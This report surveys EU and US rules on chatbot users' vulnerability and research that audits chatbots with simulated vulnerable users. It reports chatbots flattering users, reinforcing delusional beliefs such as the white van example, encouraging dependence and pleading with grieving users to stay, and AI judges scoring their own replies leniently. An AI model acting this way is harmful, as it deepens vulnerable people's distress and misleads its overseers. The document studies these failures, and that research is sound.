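OpenAI designed Trusted Contact itself and can withdraw it at any time. A law binds every company it covers, but its drafters have to define in advance when its duties apply, in words a court can use. European lawmakers have mostly listed characteristics that make people vulnerable, while US states have mostly given companies some duties toward all users and others toward minors.

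### Two European lists

The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 is the EU's main law against misleading and aggressive selling. Courts normally judge a sales practice by its effect on an average consumer, who is reasonably careful and well informed. Article 5(3) sets a different test for practices likely to distort the decisions only of a clearly identifiable group that is especially vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". Courts then consider the effect on the average member of that group, provided the trader could have foreseen the problem. A payment screen that adults would recognize may therefore be illegal if young children are likely to mistake it for part of a game.

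Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts someone's behaviour and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Neither list mentions grief, drunkenness or exhaustion. Whether they count depends on how broadly one reads the listed words, and the European Commission has read the two texts differently.

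The European Commission's 2021 guidance on the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive treats the characteristics in Article 5(3) as examples. It describes vulnerability as dynamic and situational, and treats credulity as a neutral term that could apply to any consumer. It gives the example of a trader who works out that a teenager is in a vulnerable mood because of events at home and times emotional adverts accordingly. On this reading, all three states could count. But the guidance doesn't bind courts, and people who happen to be drunk on a given night hardly seem like a "clearly identifiable group", as the directive requires.

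The directive covers grief more clearly in Article 9(c). Under that article, courts deciding whether a sales practice is aggressive must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair the customer's judgement. A clear example would be a funeral director telling a new widow that a cheap coffin would shame her husband. Heavy drunkenness could qualify too, but ordinary tiredness probably isn't serious enough. The directive has therefore contained a rule based on the customer's state since 2005, though it applies only to pressure selling by a trader who knows about that state.

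The Commission's 2025 guidelines on the AI Act are stricter. They count temporary social or economic situations, such as unemployment or heavy debt, but exclude loneliness and "grievances" because anyone may experience them. Grief is surely excluded too. Disability means a long-term impairment, which could include lasting depression or alcohol dependence but not one drunken evening or a week of bad sleep. A widower who loses his job may therefore gain protection under this article that he didn't get when his wife died.

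He still has the protection of Article 5(1)(a), which bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that impair people's decisions and cause significant harm. The ban applies to everyone, whether or not they are on a list. But it is hard to use because somebody has to prove both the technique and the harm.

### Is everyone vulnerable online?

In 2022 Natali Helberger, Marijn Sax, Joanna Strycharz and Hans-W. Micklitz argued that lists of this kind are based on a misunderstanding of digital markets. They proposed the term "digital vulnerability" for a condition that all consumers share online. In their view, it arises because companies design the environment in which people choose, build a continuing relationship with them, and collect data that can reveal when each person is easiest to persuade. For example, testing thousands of messages in an app can show which one works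 on people who have been crying, without anyone at the company intending it.

Under Article 5(3), an authority must show that a practice affects a vulnerable group. If online consumers are normally vulnerable, the authority can look at the company's conduct instead. A policy brief from the DSA Observatory (2026) proposes that exploiting digital vulnerability should count as a breach of professional diligence, the standard of care the directive requires of traders. The *Consumer Checklist* (2026) from BEUC, the European federation of consumer groups, asks lawmakers to redefine the "average consumer" so that courts take everyone's potential vulnerability online into account.

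The argument works well for design rules. It is less useful for deciding who should get scarce help, such as a call from a trained person, because a description that fits everyone can't be used to decide who should come first. The FCA's category has a similar problem, even though it covers only half the adult population.

### What the Digital Fairness Act would change

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act*, proposed on 11 November 2026, would replace the directive with a regulation, which applies directly in all 27 EU countries. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), the new Article 5(3) keeps age and credulity, replaces infirmity with disability, and adds any "specific misfortune or circumstance" serious enough to impair the consumer's judgement. The drafters took this addition from the rule on aggressive selling, so a state such as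 grief would also count in the general test. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances as well as from belonging to a category.

They also point out that the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is a "transactional decision", the kind of choice that unfair-practices law protects. This could matter more for chatbots, because a lonely user may give a companion app mostly time rather than money. If the app sends a grieving man messages begging him not to log off, a regulator could call that unfair even if he never buys anything.

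Other parts of the proposal give less protection to people in a passing state of vulnerability. In its 2025 public consultation, the Commission asked about adverts that exploit personal problems or "negative mental states", according to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2025). But the proposed Article 12 bans profile-based advertising only when the company knows with reasonable certainty that the consumer is a minor, or when it uses legally sensitive data such as health records. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that a broader ban on adverts exploiting vulnerabilities was part of the preferred option in the Commission's impact assessment. Article 13, on personalised prices, protects vulnerable adults as well as minors, but again only when the company knows about them.

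Users would also be able to switch off addictive features such as endless scrolling, according to The Brussels Times' *European Commission to better protect consumers from online scams* (2026). Domínguez de Olazábal's *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (2026) criticises the proposal for leaving too much responsibility with users. The criticism seems right for people in a bad state, since few of them will open a settings menu during a sleepless night to make an app less absorbing.

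The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions on the proposal. It would apply a year after entering into force, so probably not before 2028.

### Two columns of duties in California and New York

US states have written rules specifically for chatbots. JCOTS's *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study for Virginia's legislature by its technology commission, counts almost 100 chatbot bills in more than 30 states in 2026. By the end of July, 16 states had passed chatbot laws, and ten of the new laws had specific provisions for minors. JCOTS reports that several states concentrated on minors because a White House executive order discouraged states from regulating AI heavily but made an exception for child safety.

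New York's AI companion law took effect on 5 November 2025 and California's SB 243 on 1 January 2026. *AB 1988* (2026), a staff analysis of a later bill by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, describes what SB 243 requires.

| | Duties to every user | Duties only to minors |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 243 | Follow a published protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Disclose that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person could be misled. | If the company knows the user is a minor: always disclose that the chatbot is AI, remind the user at least every three hours to take a break, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit content. |
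| New York, companion law | Follow a protocol that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. State at the start, and at least every three hours, that the user is not talking to a human. | None |

The crisis protocols protect users based on their current condition, and they cover adults as well as minors. The Legal Examiner's *AI Chatbots Used as Therapists, Companions* describes California's protocol as a safeguard for minors who talk about suicide, but the law applies it to any user.

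California's other protections for minors depend on whether the company knows a user is a minor. A company that never asks about age will know about fewer minors and have to send fewer reminders, which gives it a reason not to ask. The reminders are a mild measure, and three hours is a long interval. A teenager who chats for two and a half hours every night would never get one.

Both laws cover only "companion" chatbots but define the term differently. California includes systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, with exceptions for uses such as customer service. The committee's staff think general chatbots such as ChatGPT can qualify. A cable and broadband trade group considers California's definition too broad and prefers New York's, which describes systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. JCOTS sees no meaningful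 policy distinction between products sold as companions and general chatbots that people use for company, because the risks come from the same technology and design features.

### What users already know

Both states rely heavily on telling people that the chatbot isn't human. For over a year, the research institute Data & Society talked to chatbot users, therapists, engineers and others about how people use chatbots for emotional support. Oduro (2026), in *Protecting the Public from Chatbot Harms*, reports that participants generally knew they were talking to a machine and found comfort in it anyway, often when they were alone and felt unable to share their grief or shame with anyone else.

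If so, the most common duty in these laws, disclosing that the chatbot is software, corrects a mistake that few adults make. The participants may be more thoughtful than the average user, and a young child or a person with delusions could still be confused, so disclosure can still help. But repeated reminders don't help a widower who already knows that his companion is software.

Oduro also found that the state laws typically restrict chatbot design only for minors, although chatbots can mimic intimacy with users of any age or escalate their distress. Oduro proposes restricting features that encourage dependence for everyone and making chatbots less engaging as a conversation gets longer. Companies would also report how often their crisis triggers fire and how many of the flags are wrong. Calculations like those in this report could then use real rates instead of invented ones.

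JCOTS found documented harm among adults as well as minors, and it similarly recommends that any new Virginia law reduce extreme harms for all users. It also concedes that little scientific evidence links particular design features to harm across the population, so a legislature that restricts those features now would be acting on case reports and plausible mechanisms.

### California's "credible crisis expression"

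AB 1988, which Assemblymember Gail Pellerin introduced in 2026, would add a much stronger state-based rule. A credible crisis expression is a statement that reasonably indicates an intent or desire to harm oneself or others. Companies would have to judge this from context and not from keywords alone. The bill would work as follows:

1. The company monitors conversations for credible crisis expressions, whatever the user's age.
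2. After one such statement, the chatbot warns the user that another within 72 hours will pause the conversation. The warning must acknowledge the user's distress, encourage human support and display the 988 crisis line.
3. After a second statement within 72 hours, the chatbot stops replying and shows a similar message.
4. The pause lasts until a human moderator has read the statement in context and decided what to do. Depending on the company's policy, the moderator may lift the pause, close the account, or notify a contact or the authorities.

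Requiring two flagged statements before a pause would make the pauses more accurate than the warnings. At the invented rates used earlier for crisis software, there would be 1,350 correct flags and 9,985 wrong ones per million users, so 12% of warnings would be correct. If half of the correctly flagged users and a tenth of the wrongly flagged users made another flagged statement within 72 hours, the company would pause 675 people in crisis and about 999 others, so 40% of the pauses would be correct. But software tends to repeat its mistakes, and a novelist working on a suicide scene may trigger it twice in ten minutes. If a third of the wrongly flagged users were flagged again, only 17% of the pauses would be correct.

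The two-statement rule also conflicts with good clinical practice. Suppose a user hints at suicide and the chatbot asks whether she is thinking of killing herself, as a psychologist would. If she says yes, that could count as her second statement, and the chatbot would stop responding just after she had told the truth. To lessen the effect on users, the drafters forbade companies to describe the pause as a punishment or to label the user's risk, but the bill sets no deadline for the human review, so the pause could outlast the crisis.

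Pellerin argues that the interruption creates a clear break and directs people to trained professionals. Didi Hirsch, a mental health charity, sponsored the bill. A pause could have stopped Sophie Rottenberg's chatbot from helping with her farewell note, if the software had recognised her earlier messages about suicide. But no trial shows whether people contact a crisis line or open another app when a chatbot stops answering. The bill was before the Assembly's privacy committee on 16 April 2026 and was due to go to the Health Committee next.

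### A federal rule based on age

The GUARD Act, a bill by Senator Josh Hawley, comes closest to a pure age rule. It would ban AI companions for minors and make it a crime for companies to let their chatbots engage in sexually explicit conduct with minors or urge them to harm themselves, according to the Office of Senator Hawley's *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026). The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* reports that the bill would also require companies to tell users of every age that the chatbot isn't human and has no professional credentials.

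Adults would bear much of the burden of the ban, because companies offering AI companions would have to verify every user's age. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, acknowledges that senators narrowed the bill but objects to the remaining age checks, the vague definitions and the heavier penalties. So even a rule based on age can leave companies unsure which products count as AI companions.

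The Senate Judiciary Committee passed the bill unanimously on 30 April 2026 and sent it to the full Senate in May. The bill will lapse unless both houses pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027. In November, senators hoped to pass a different child-safety measure as part of the annual defence bill. That measure would make it easier for victims of online child sexual exploitation to sue platforms (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

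### A widower at three in the morning

Suppose a 45-year-old man whose wife died in September opens a companion app at midnight and at three is still writing about how much he misses her. The table shows what each law or bill would require if it applied to him.

| | While he writes about missing her | If he writes that he wants to die |
|---|---|---|
| EU directive | The company may not exploit his grief to press him into a purchase | Nothing more |
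| EU AI Act | The company may not manipulate him in ways likely to cause significant harm | Nothing more |
| Digital Fairness Act (proposal) | His grief could count in judging whether the app's tactics are unfair, including tactics that keep him talking | Nothing more |
| California, SB 243 | Disclosure that the chatbot is AI, if he could reasonably be misled | Referral to a crisis service |
| New York, companion law | A notice at midnight and again at three that he isn't talking to a human | Referral to a crisis service |
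| California, AB 1988 (bill) | Nothing | A warning, then a pause if he repeats it within 72 hours |
| GUARD Act (bill) | An age check and a notice that the chatbot isn't human | Nothing more |

In California, a 15-year-old whom the app knew to be a minor would get a reminder at three to take a break, but the app would not have to remind the widower, who probably needs sleep just as badly.

He might also write something ambiguous, such as "I just want to be with her again". Many bereaved people say this without any thought of suicide, but some are thinking of it. If the company wrongly takes the sentence as suicidal, under SB 243 it shows him a helpline number he doesn't need. Two such sentences could, under AB 1988, stop the conversation until a stranger had read it.

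### Certain rules or broad ones

A company can check its product against a list before launch, and a regulator can prove a breach without arguing about anyone's state of mind. For example, a tester can check California's three-hour reminder by using an account registered to a 15-year-old. Open standards cover people the drafters didn't think of, but they leave companies unsure what to do. The FCA's standard has this weakness, and the same uncertainty could cost companies more under European law because the penalties would be larger. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover under the Digital Fairness Act.

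Industry groups also object on privacy grounds. *Protecting Vulnerable Consumers Online* (2026) summarises a discussion hosted by CCIA, a trade association for technology companies. Participants warned that a more dynamic definition of vulnerability would require companies to infer more about people's health and circumstances. *The DFA Vulnerability Paradox* (2026), from the privacy think tank CIPL, calls new rules redundant and harmful to privacy. The claim of redundancy is partly right, since the directive already covers traders who knowingly exploit a misfortune.

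The privacy argument is strong only against duties that require a company to identify vulnerable users. A company can't refer only suicidal users to a helpline without monitoring users for signs of suicidal thoughts. But it can avoid exploiting grief without knowing who is grieving, for example by designing its app never to plead with anyone to stay. The proposal's articles on advertising and pricing also state that traders need not process extra data to find out who is a minor or vulnerable.

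The European directive combines its general standard with a blacklist of practices that are always unfair, and the proposal would add a list of deceptive designs that the Commission could extend without a new law. American states could use the same structure for companion chatbots. They could ban a few specific tactics, such as begging a user not to leave, for users of all ages, and rely on a general ban on exploiting distress to cover future tactics.

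## Tests of chatbots with simulated vulnerable users

A regulator can check California's three-hour reminder with one test account. Checking whether a chatbot is safe for a widower late at night is much harder, because that depends on his condition and on all the messages he and the chatbot have already exchanged.

The simplest safety tests send a chatbot one message from an anonymous user and score the reply. Suppose the message asks for help with leaving an office job to open a bakery, and the chatbot answers with enthusiasm and a to-do list. Most people would find this useful. But a woman who is becoming manic and has slept three hours a night all week might resign the next morning. A judge who sees only the message and the reply has to give the same score in both cases.

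Testing a single reply also misses effects that build up over an evening. A chatbot that agrees once with a lonely man that his friends have let him down is offering ordinary sympathy, but if it agrees ten times, he may not want to call any of them.

### A test with 30 kinds of user

*Vulnerability-Amplifying Interaction Loops* (Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes a test called SIM-VAIL that addresses both problems. An AI model plays a user with a psychiatric vulnerability and an aim, sends a chatbot up to ten messages, and gets a reply to each. Nature Medicine published a revised version, *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health*, on 7 August 2026, according to *New audit framework finds AI chatbots reinforce mental health risk patterns* in Becker's Behavioral Health.

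Each simulated user had depression, psychosis, mania, obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) or insecure attachment, which involves a strong fear of being abandoned. Each also had one of six aims:

- to have a belief confirmed
- to get approval for a risky action
- to get reassurance, often as a way of avoiding something
- to make the chatbot a main source of emotional support
- to hear that the symptoms were nothing serious
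- to have the suffering or the high energy admired

The combinations make 30 profiles. The simulated user for each profile had three conversations with each of nine models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and Meta, for a total of 810.

Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored every turn and every whole conversation from 1 to 10 on 13 dimensions that three psychiatrists had selected. Two dimensions are general measures of how concerning the chatbot's behaviour was and of its therapeutic quality. The rest cover particular faults, such as enabling self-harm, flattery, reinforcing distorted beliefs, encouraging dependence and giving unsafe medical advice. With 6,367 turns, this came to more than 90,000 ratings.

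The chatbots behaved worst with users who had psychosis or mania and best with those who had OCD, but much also depended on what the user wanted. Users with OCD mostly got acceptable replies unless they leaned on the chatbot for emotional support or asked for help with a risky plan, which for them meant making their rituals more efficient. Conversations were especially risky when users with depression wanted admiration, users with mania played down their symptoms, or users with psychosis sought closeness. Even a company that knew every user's diagnosis would therefore lack important information, because the same person may want different things at different times.

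Concern scores tended to rise as conversations went on, most steeply in conversations involving mania or psychosis. Some conversations stayed safe, some deteriorated gradually, some went wrong soon after the first turn and stayed that way, and the rest got worse before recovering. A test that stopped after one reply would miss the gradual cases, and it couldn't distinguish a chatbot that corrects itself from one that doesn't.

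Newer models were safer than older ones, except for xAI's Grok. Grok 4 had the worst average score and Claude Sonnet 4.5 the best. For a follow-up experiment, Weilnhammer and colleagues looked for conversations in which a reply scored at least 7 out of 10 for concern and came early enough for the conversation to continue. Only 2 of the 90 conversations with Claude Sonnet 4.5 qualified, compared with 516 of the 720 with the other eight models. The newest of the nine models dates from September 2025, so the scores are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but they show that a company can greatly reduce this kind of failure.

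### A white van on the street

*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior in mental health* includes an exchange that shows how a chatbot can begin to affirm a user's suspicions. The user says that the same white van keeps parking on the street at odd times and feels that the driver is watching, perhaps because the user is important. The chatbot replies enthusiastically that it understands, and adds that people often mistake "awareness and intuition" for paranoia.

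The reply sounds kind, but it treats a suspicion as a special ability. Weilnhammer and colleagues describe how the user can then feel understood and offer a more elaborate interpretation, which the chatbot also validates, and the belief hardens. By the eighth message the user might be explaining how a neighbour is working with the driver.

A better reply would take the feeling seriously without endorsing the explanation. The chatbot could acknowledge that the thought of being watched is unsettling, mention a few ordinary reasons for a van to park there, and ask how the user has been sleeping and whether a friend or doctor knows. Flatly contradicting the user would probably also fail. One of the journal's reviewers pointed out that validating emotions is a foundation of good therapy for psychosis, and that the harm begins when a therapist validates the belief itself.

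As another reviewer noted, scores might rise because the chatbot gets worse as the conversation continues, whatever the user writes, rather than because the user and the chatbot influence each other. Weilnhammer and colleagues therefore went back to the first seriously concerning reply in each suitable conversation and changed a single message. When they made the user's preceding message calmer, the chatbot gave a much less concerning reply. In a separate run, they replaced the concerning reply with a safer one, and the chatbot's next five replies scored 0.4 to 0.7 points lower for concern than in the original version.

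This is encouraging for designers, because one good reply improved several later ones, though not by much on a ten-point scale. It is weaker evidence about users, because the simulated user had instructions to keep pursuing its aim and pushed only slightly less hard after a safer reply. The experiment shows that a chatbot's mistakes make its later mistakes more likely, but not that they strengthen a real person's delusion.

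### Can an AI play the patient and the judge?

To check the simulation, Weilnhammer and colleagues asked 27 British and American doctors to rate single exchanges. In 80% of the ratings, the doctors considered the simulated user's message plausible or genuine. The doctors also scored how concerning the chatbot's replies were. Their scores had a correlation of 0.49 with the AI judge's, while the scores of two doctors who rated the same exchange had a correlation of 0.41. The AI judge therefore agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another, though agreement was modest in both cases.

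The doctors saw one exchange at a time, so they couldn't check the build-up over a conversation. A psychiatrist who read whole conversations agreed more closely with the AI judge, but that psychiatrist, Weilnhammer, had helped design the test.

AI judges can also rate their own replies leniently. When four of the tested models scored the conversations, they rated their own replies 0.9 points less concerning on average than the other three judges did. The gap was 1.8 points for Grok 4 and 0.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. SIM-VAIL's main judge was not one of the nine chatbots tested, which avoids this bias. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 played the simulated users, even when it was also the chatbot being tested, and it is unclear whether this helped it get the best score.

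The researchers tested all nine models without the instructions, memory and safety software that the finished products use. Anthropic's tests of Claude show that such instructions can make a large difference in long conversations. The University of Oxford cautions that a stress test can't show how often these problems occur in ordinary use.

Weilnhammer and colleagues repeated the test with simulated healthy users who had the same six aims, and the chatbots gave them less concerning replies. In slides from March 2026, they present this as evidence that the risk depends on the user's vulnerability. But the healthy users made milder requests. For example, a manic user seeking approval might be planning a huge financial bet after not sleeping, while a healthy one might be tempted to overspend. The chatbots' only information about these users came from their messages, so the milder requests could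 explain much of the difference in replies.

SIM-VAIL is also limited as a test of passing states. The mania profile comes closest to testing one, since its instructions describe a user whose mood is currently elevated. Insecure attachment can last for decades. No profile is built around grief, drunkenness or exhaustion, and no simulated user recovers. The slides do describe the right problem, which is that a reply can be warm and well informed but still clinically wrong because the model has misjudged the user's current state.

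### The same advice for different people

Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025), in *Safe for Whom*, avoided the problem of unequal requests by keeping the advice fixed and changing only what the judge knew about the user. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro questions anyone might have about health and money, such as whether to pay off debt or invest. People with professional experience in healthcare or financial advice wrote profiles of users with low, medium and high vulnerability. An AI judge then scored each reply from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once without the user's profile and once with it.

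Without a profile of the user, the judge scored the replies at about 5 ("safe"). When it knew that the user was highly vulnerable, it scored the same replies at about 3 ("somewhat unsafe"). This happened with all three models and both topics. For users with low vulnerability, the score stayed at 5 or rose to 6. The safety of advice can depend on the user's circumstances. Putting $200 a month into shares may be sensible for a couple with savings, but it could get a man who is behind on his rent evicted.

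To test whether users could solve the problem by telling the chatbot more, Kempermann and colleagues added one, three or five facts from the profile to each question and collected new replies. Scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, still about a point below the score from a judge without the profile. Scores did not clearly differ between the facts that users said they would mention and those that professionals considered most relevant, partly because the two lists were very similar.

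The size of these gaps is doubtful because the researchers' instructions to the judge helped create them. The instructions let a judge that had a user's profile subtract a point for highly vulnerable users and add one for users with low vulnerability. That adjustment could account for half of the two-point drop and all of the gap that remained after disclosure. No human experts checked the scores either. The general finding is still believable, since advice that ignores a person's debts or illness is bound to suit some people badly.

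The study supports giving evaluators more context, but it provides almost no evidence about passing states. Each profile contains 14 facts, including age, income, debt, education, location, health and family situation. The widow's profile would hardly change between January and March. "Married" would become "widowed", and it would still read "widowed" years after she had recovered. The profile would not record that she had slept three hours or drunk a bottle of wine. Some of the facts can change quickly, as income does when someone loses a job, but Kempermann and colleagues did not compare the same person before and after such a change. Their results are just as compatible with a group rule that protects everyone in heavy debt.

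### What real users add

Tests with simulated users can't show whether a real person comes back the next week or lies awake after closing the app. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (Chu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied about 47,000 messages from real conversations. Users of the companion apps Replika and Character.AI donated some of them, and the rest came from a study in which 110 people chatted with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 every week for four weeks.

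Chu and colleagues developed the AI Companion Vulnerability-Response Taxonomy and used an AI model to apply it to every message. Each user message is classified as distress about an outside event, distress from within, a request for help, the expression of an important belief, or not vulnerable. Each chatbot reply is placed in one of seven categories, such as advice, follow-up questions, emotional validation or agreement with a belief. Because the labels apply to messages rather than people, the same user can be classified as vulnerable in one message and not vulnerable in the next.

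The researchers then estimated π(a | s), the probability that the chatbot gives a reply of type *a* when the user's latest message is of type *s*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the preferences that would best explain observed behaviour. On conversations held back for checking, this method performed about as well overall as counting how often each type of reply followed each type of message. The estimates can therefore be read as smoothed frequencies, and they don't show what a company trained its chatbot to do.

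Over the four weeks, GPT-4.1 asked distressed users fewer and fewer questions. When the distress came from within, the share of replies that were follow-up questions fell by about 8 percentage points a week, or roughly 25 points in total. Replies that set a limit, pushed back or referred the user elsewhere became more common, but few of these added replies challenged what the user had said. A safety test run only in the first week would have missed these changes.

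Fewer questions may not mean worse support, though. GPT-4.1 had access to earlier sessions, which by the fourth week may already have contained the answers. The mix of distressed and ordinary messages hardly changed from week to week, so users are less likely to have caused the decline. The analysis covers only what the chatbot wrote, so it doesn't show whether anyone felt better.

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) did ask users how they felt. They built a role-play companion service on GPT-4.1, and 102 adults used it for a week and then stopped for a week. Prompts in the chat asked about their mood three times a day. Participants also filled in a depression questionnaire at the start, after one week and after two.

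The researchers divided participants into a healthy group and three vulnerable groups based on their initial levels of depression, loneliness and social anxiety. The healthy group stayed fairly stable. The vulnerable groups felt some relief while using the companions, but their moods fluctuated more, and in some cases their depressive symptoms got worse after they stopped. The timing and duration of risky content in their conversations also varied more. A company that measured only how users felt at the end of a chat could easily conclude that its product was helping them.

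The study can't show that the companions caused the decline, because every participant used one. Some may have missed a companion they had grown used to, or had a bad week for other reasons. The questionnaire also normally covers the previous two weeks, so the last answers included the week of use as well as the week without. The researchers also excluded people with serious current mental health conditions, the group there is most reason to worry about.

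Deng and colleagues recommend that companies consider users' vulnerability as well as their age at sign-up, then adapt the safeguards over time. Adapting them is essential because a sign-up questionnaire would probably have put the widow in the healthy group in January, and without later checks she would still be there in March.

### One person in three states

None of these studies tests the same person before, during and after a bad period. Such a test would keep the profile fixed and change only the person's condition. It could give the simulated widow the same job, savings, house and writing style throughout, and use one account with memory switched on.

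| | January | March | The next January |
|---|---|---|---|
| Husband | Alive | Died last month | Died eleven months ago |
| Sleep | Eight hours | Three hours | Seven hours |
| Alcohol | Rarely | Most evenings | Rarely |
| Good response to an offer on her house | Help with the price and terms | The same help, and a suggestion to wait until morning | Help with the price and terms |

She still misses her husband in the last column, but she is sleeping and has stopped drinking. In each phase she would ask the same questions in the same words, some about the house and some about recipes and spreadsheets. She would mention how she has been sleeping and drinking in one version but not in the other, where the chatbot could infer her condition only from the hour and her earlier conversations. Comparing the two would show whether a chatbot fails because it doesn't detect her condition or because it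 detects it and responds badly.

The test also needs a control account, in which the same woman asks the same questions over the same year but nothing bad happens to her. Otherwise a change that comes from long use, like the one Chu and colleagues found, could look like a response to her grief. If *A* is the share of conversations about the house in which the chatbot suggests waiting, two numbers summarise the result:

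Response to the state = change in *A* from January to March − the same change in the control account

Leftover caution = change in *A* from January to the next January − the same change in the control account

Suppose the chatbot suggests waiting in 10% of these conversations in January, 70% in March and 40% the next January, while the rates for the control account are 10%, 15% and 20%. The response to her state is 60 − 5 = 55 points, which is good. The leftover caution is 30 − 10 = 20 points, so the chatbot still treats her as unwell in many conversations after she has recovered.

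The right amount of leftover caution depends on the user's condition. After one drunken evening, it should be gone by the next morning, but some should remain after a suicide attempt, which raises the risk for years. Clinicians and financial advisers should agree on the right amount for each condition before they see any replies. They should also score a sample of replies for safety, so that the result doesn't depend on an AI judge alone.

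With 20 profiles, three phases, five questions and three repeats, each version would take 900 conversations. Two versions and the control accounts would take 2,700 conversations per chatbot, 30 times as many as SIM-VAIL used. AI models could run them with little human work.

If the safety scores differed widely between profiles but hardly changed between phases, the results would count against state-based protection, because a company could rely mostly on lasting facts about its users. If the scores changed mainly between phases, an age check or a sign-up form would miss most of the danger.

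Simulations can't show what people do with a chatbot's advice, so some of this work needs volunteers. Researchers can't cause bereavement for an experiment, but they could study nurses, whose shifts regularly exhaust them. The nurses could use a chatbot to work through similar money decisions after three night shifts and again after three days off, with half starting rested and half tired. The researchers could then compare the choices and ask a week later which ones the nurses still agreed with.

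## A proposal to govern situations instead of groups

A chatbot that adapts to a user's grief or exhaustion needs rules about what it may infer from her messages and how long it may act on that inference. In October 2026 Xu and colleagues, a team of philosophers and computer scientists in China, proposed such rules for chatbots that remember their users and speak to them warmly. They want companies to look for a "vulnerability situation" instead of relying on the user's group. Such a situation arises when the user's condition, the conversation, the developing relationship and the product's design together make a caring reply more likely to do serious harm.

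### Why not treat everyone alike?

Xu and colleagues object to making chatbots colder, whether by having them refuse to discuss self-harm or by removing sympathetic phrases from every reply. Their first objection is that this would take away real benefits. They cite a 2024 survey by Bethanie Maples and colleagues, in which 3% of 1,006 students who used the companion app Replika said it had stopped their suicidal thoughts. The survey had no comparison group, so some of those students might have felt better anyway.

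Cold wording also doesn't remove the danger. Over weeks, a chatbot that offers a user brisk lists of options at three every morning can replace her friends as thoroughly as one that says it understands her.

The last objection is that users who want a sympathetic chatbot will find one elsewhere, probably with fewer safeguards. This is plausible, but the two works cited for it date from 2011 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so neither can show how many people leave a chatbot that becomes less sympathetic.

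These arguments count against refusals and coldness, but they barely apply to mild universal defaults such as an overnight hold on resignation letters, which doesn't make the conversation any colder.

### Three objections to lists

Lists of vulnerable groups are never complete, and the groups overlap. Xu and colleagues give the example of a 78-year-old who lives alone, has heart failure and is grieving for a spouse. If the rules for older, ill and isolated people conflict, a system could apply the strictest one, but then every further misfortune brings another restriction. It could instead apply the first rule that matches, but then the user's treatment depends on the order of the list.

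Their second objection is that lists treat vulnerability as permanent. A company checks once, at registration, and treats the user the same way from then on. Like Luna, who describes vulnerability as layered, Xu and colleagues think it depends on the kind of risk as well as the time. Someone may be hard to mislead about facts but easily become attached to a chatbot.

Third, a list meant as a reminder to take care becomes a judgment about a person. The label can stigmatise her and give the company an excuse to ignore what she says she needs. And if mentioning a diagnosis switches off features, users will learn to hide it.

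The first objection is weaker than it seems, because an incomplete list can still be useful. A law that protects children is no worse for leaving out widowers, who may need a different law. The third objection is more serious for chatbots, because they depend on what users are willing to tell them.

### What makes a situation dangerous

Xu and colleagues describe a vulnerability situation in terms of four elements. For the widow at one in the morning, they might be:

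- **User condition:** She is grieving, has slept three hours and has a long history with the chatbot.
- **Content:** She has an offer on her house and wants to hear that she should accept it.
- **Relationship:** She used to ask her sister about such things and now asks the chatbot.
- **Product and institution:** The chatbot remembers her and is available all night, and no human supervises the conversation.

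Changing one element changes the danger. If she asked the same question at noon on an estate agent's website, a bad answer could still cost her money, but she would not come to treat the website as her closest confidant. The company controls the fourth element directly and can make it safer without knowing anything about her mood.

The framework then distinguishes five types of situation by how a well-meant reply can do harm:

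- In a *physical* situation, the user's body or life is at risk. A soothing reply can delay a call for help in an emergency. Someone with chronic pain, however, needs practical help and shouldn't get a crisis script every time she mentions it.
- In an *emotional* situation, she has little strength left to absorb a clumsy reply. A chatbot can deepen her despair by mirroring it, and constant reassurance can make her need more of it.
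- In a *cognitive* situation, she may take the chatbot's agreement as evidence, as the simulated user with the white van did.
- In an *autonomy* situation, someone else is pressing her to decide, or the chatbot is gradually taking over her decisions. She may sincerely agree in both cases.
- In a *relational* situation, she becomes so attached that the chatbot begins to replace other people.

The widow may be in the last four at once. The reply should then meet the requirements of all of them and deal with the most urgent first. Xu and colleagues set out these steps:

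1. The system notices cues in the conversation.
2. It identifies which situations are present.
3. It weighs seven principles: avoiding harm, doing good, justice, autonomy, respect, strengthening ties with other people, and extra protection for certain groups.
4. It adjusts the reply.
5. If the danger is both present and severe, it escalates, for example by giving emergency contacts.
6. It revises its assessment as the situation changes and drops it when the situation ends.

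The third step is the vaguest. The framework gives no numerical weights, and Xu and colleagues say it is not a decision procedure, so two companies could follow every step and still write different replies.

### Groups as a prior

Group membership enters at the third step as a "prior". In statistics, a prior is an estimate made before the evidence arrives. Xu and colleagues use the word without numbers, but the standard formula shows what they mean:

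odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

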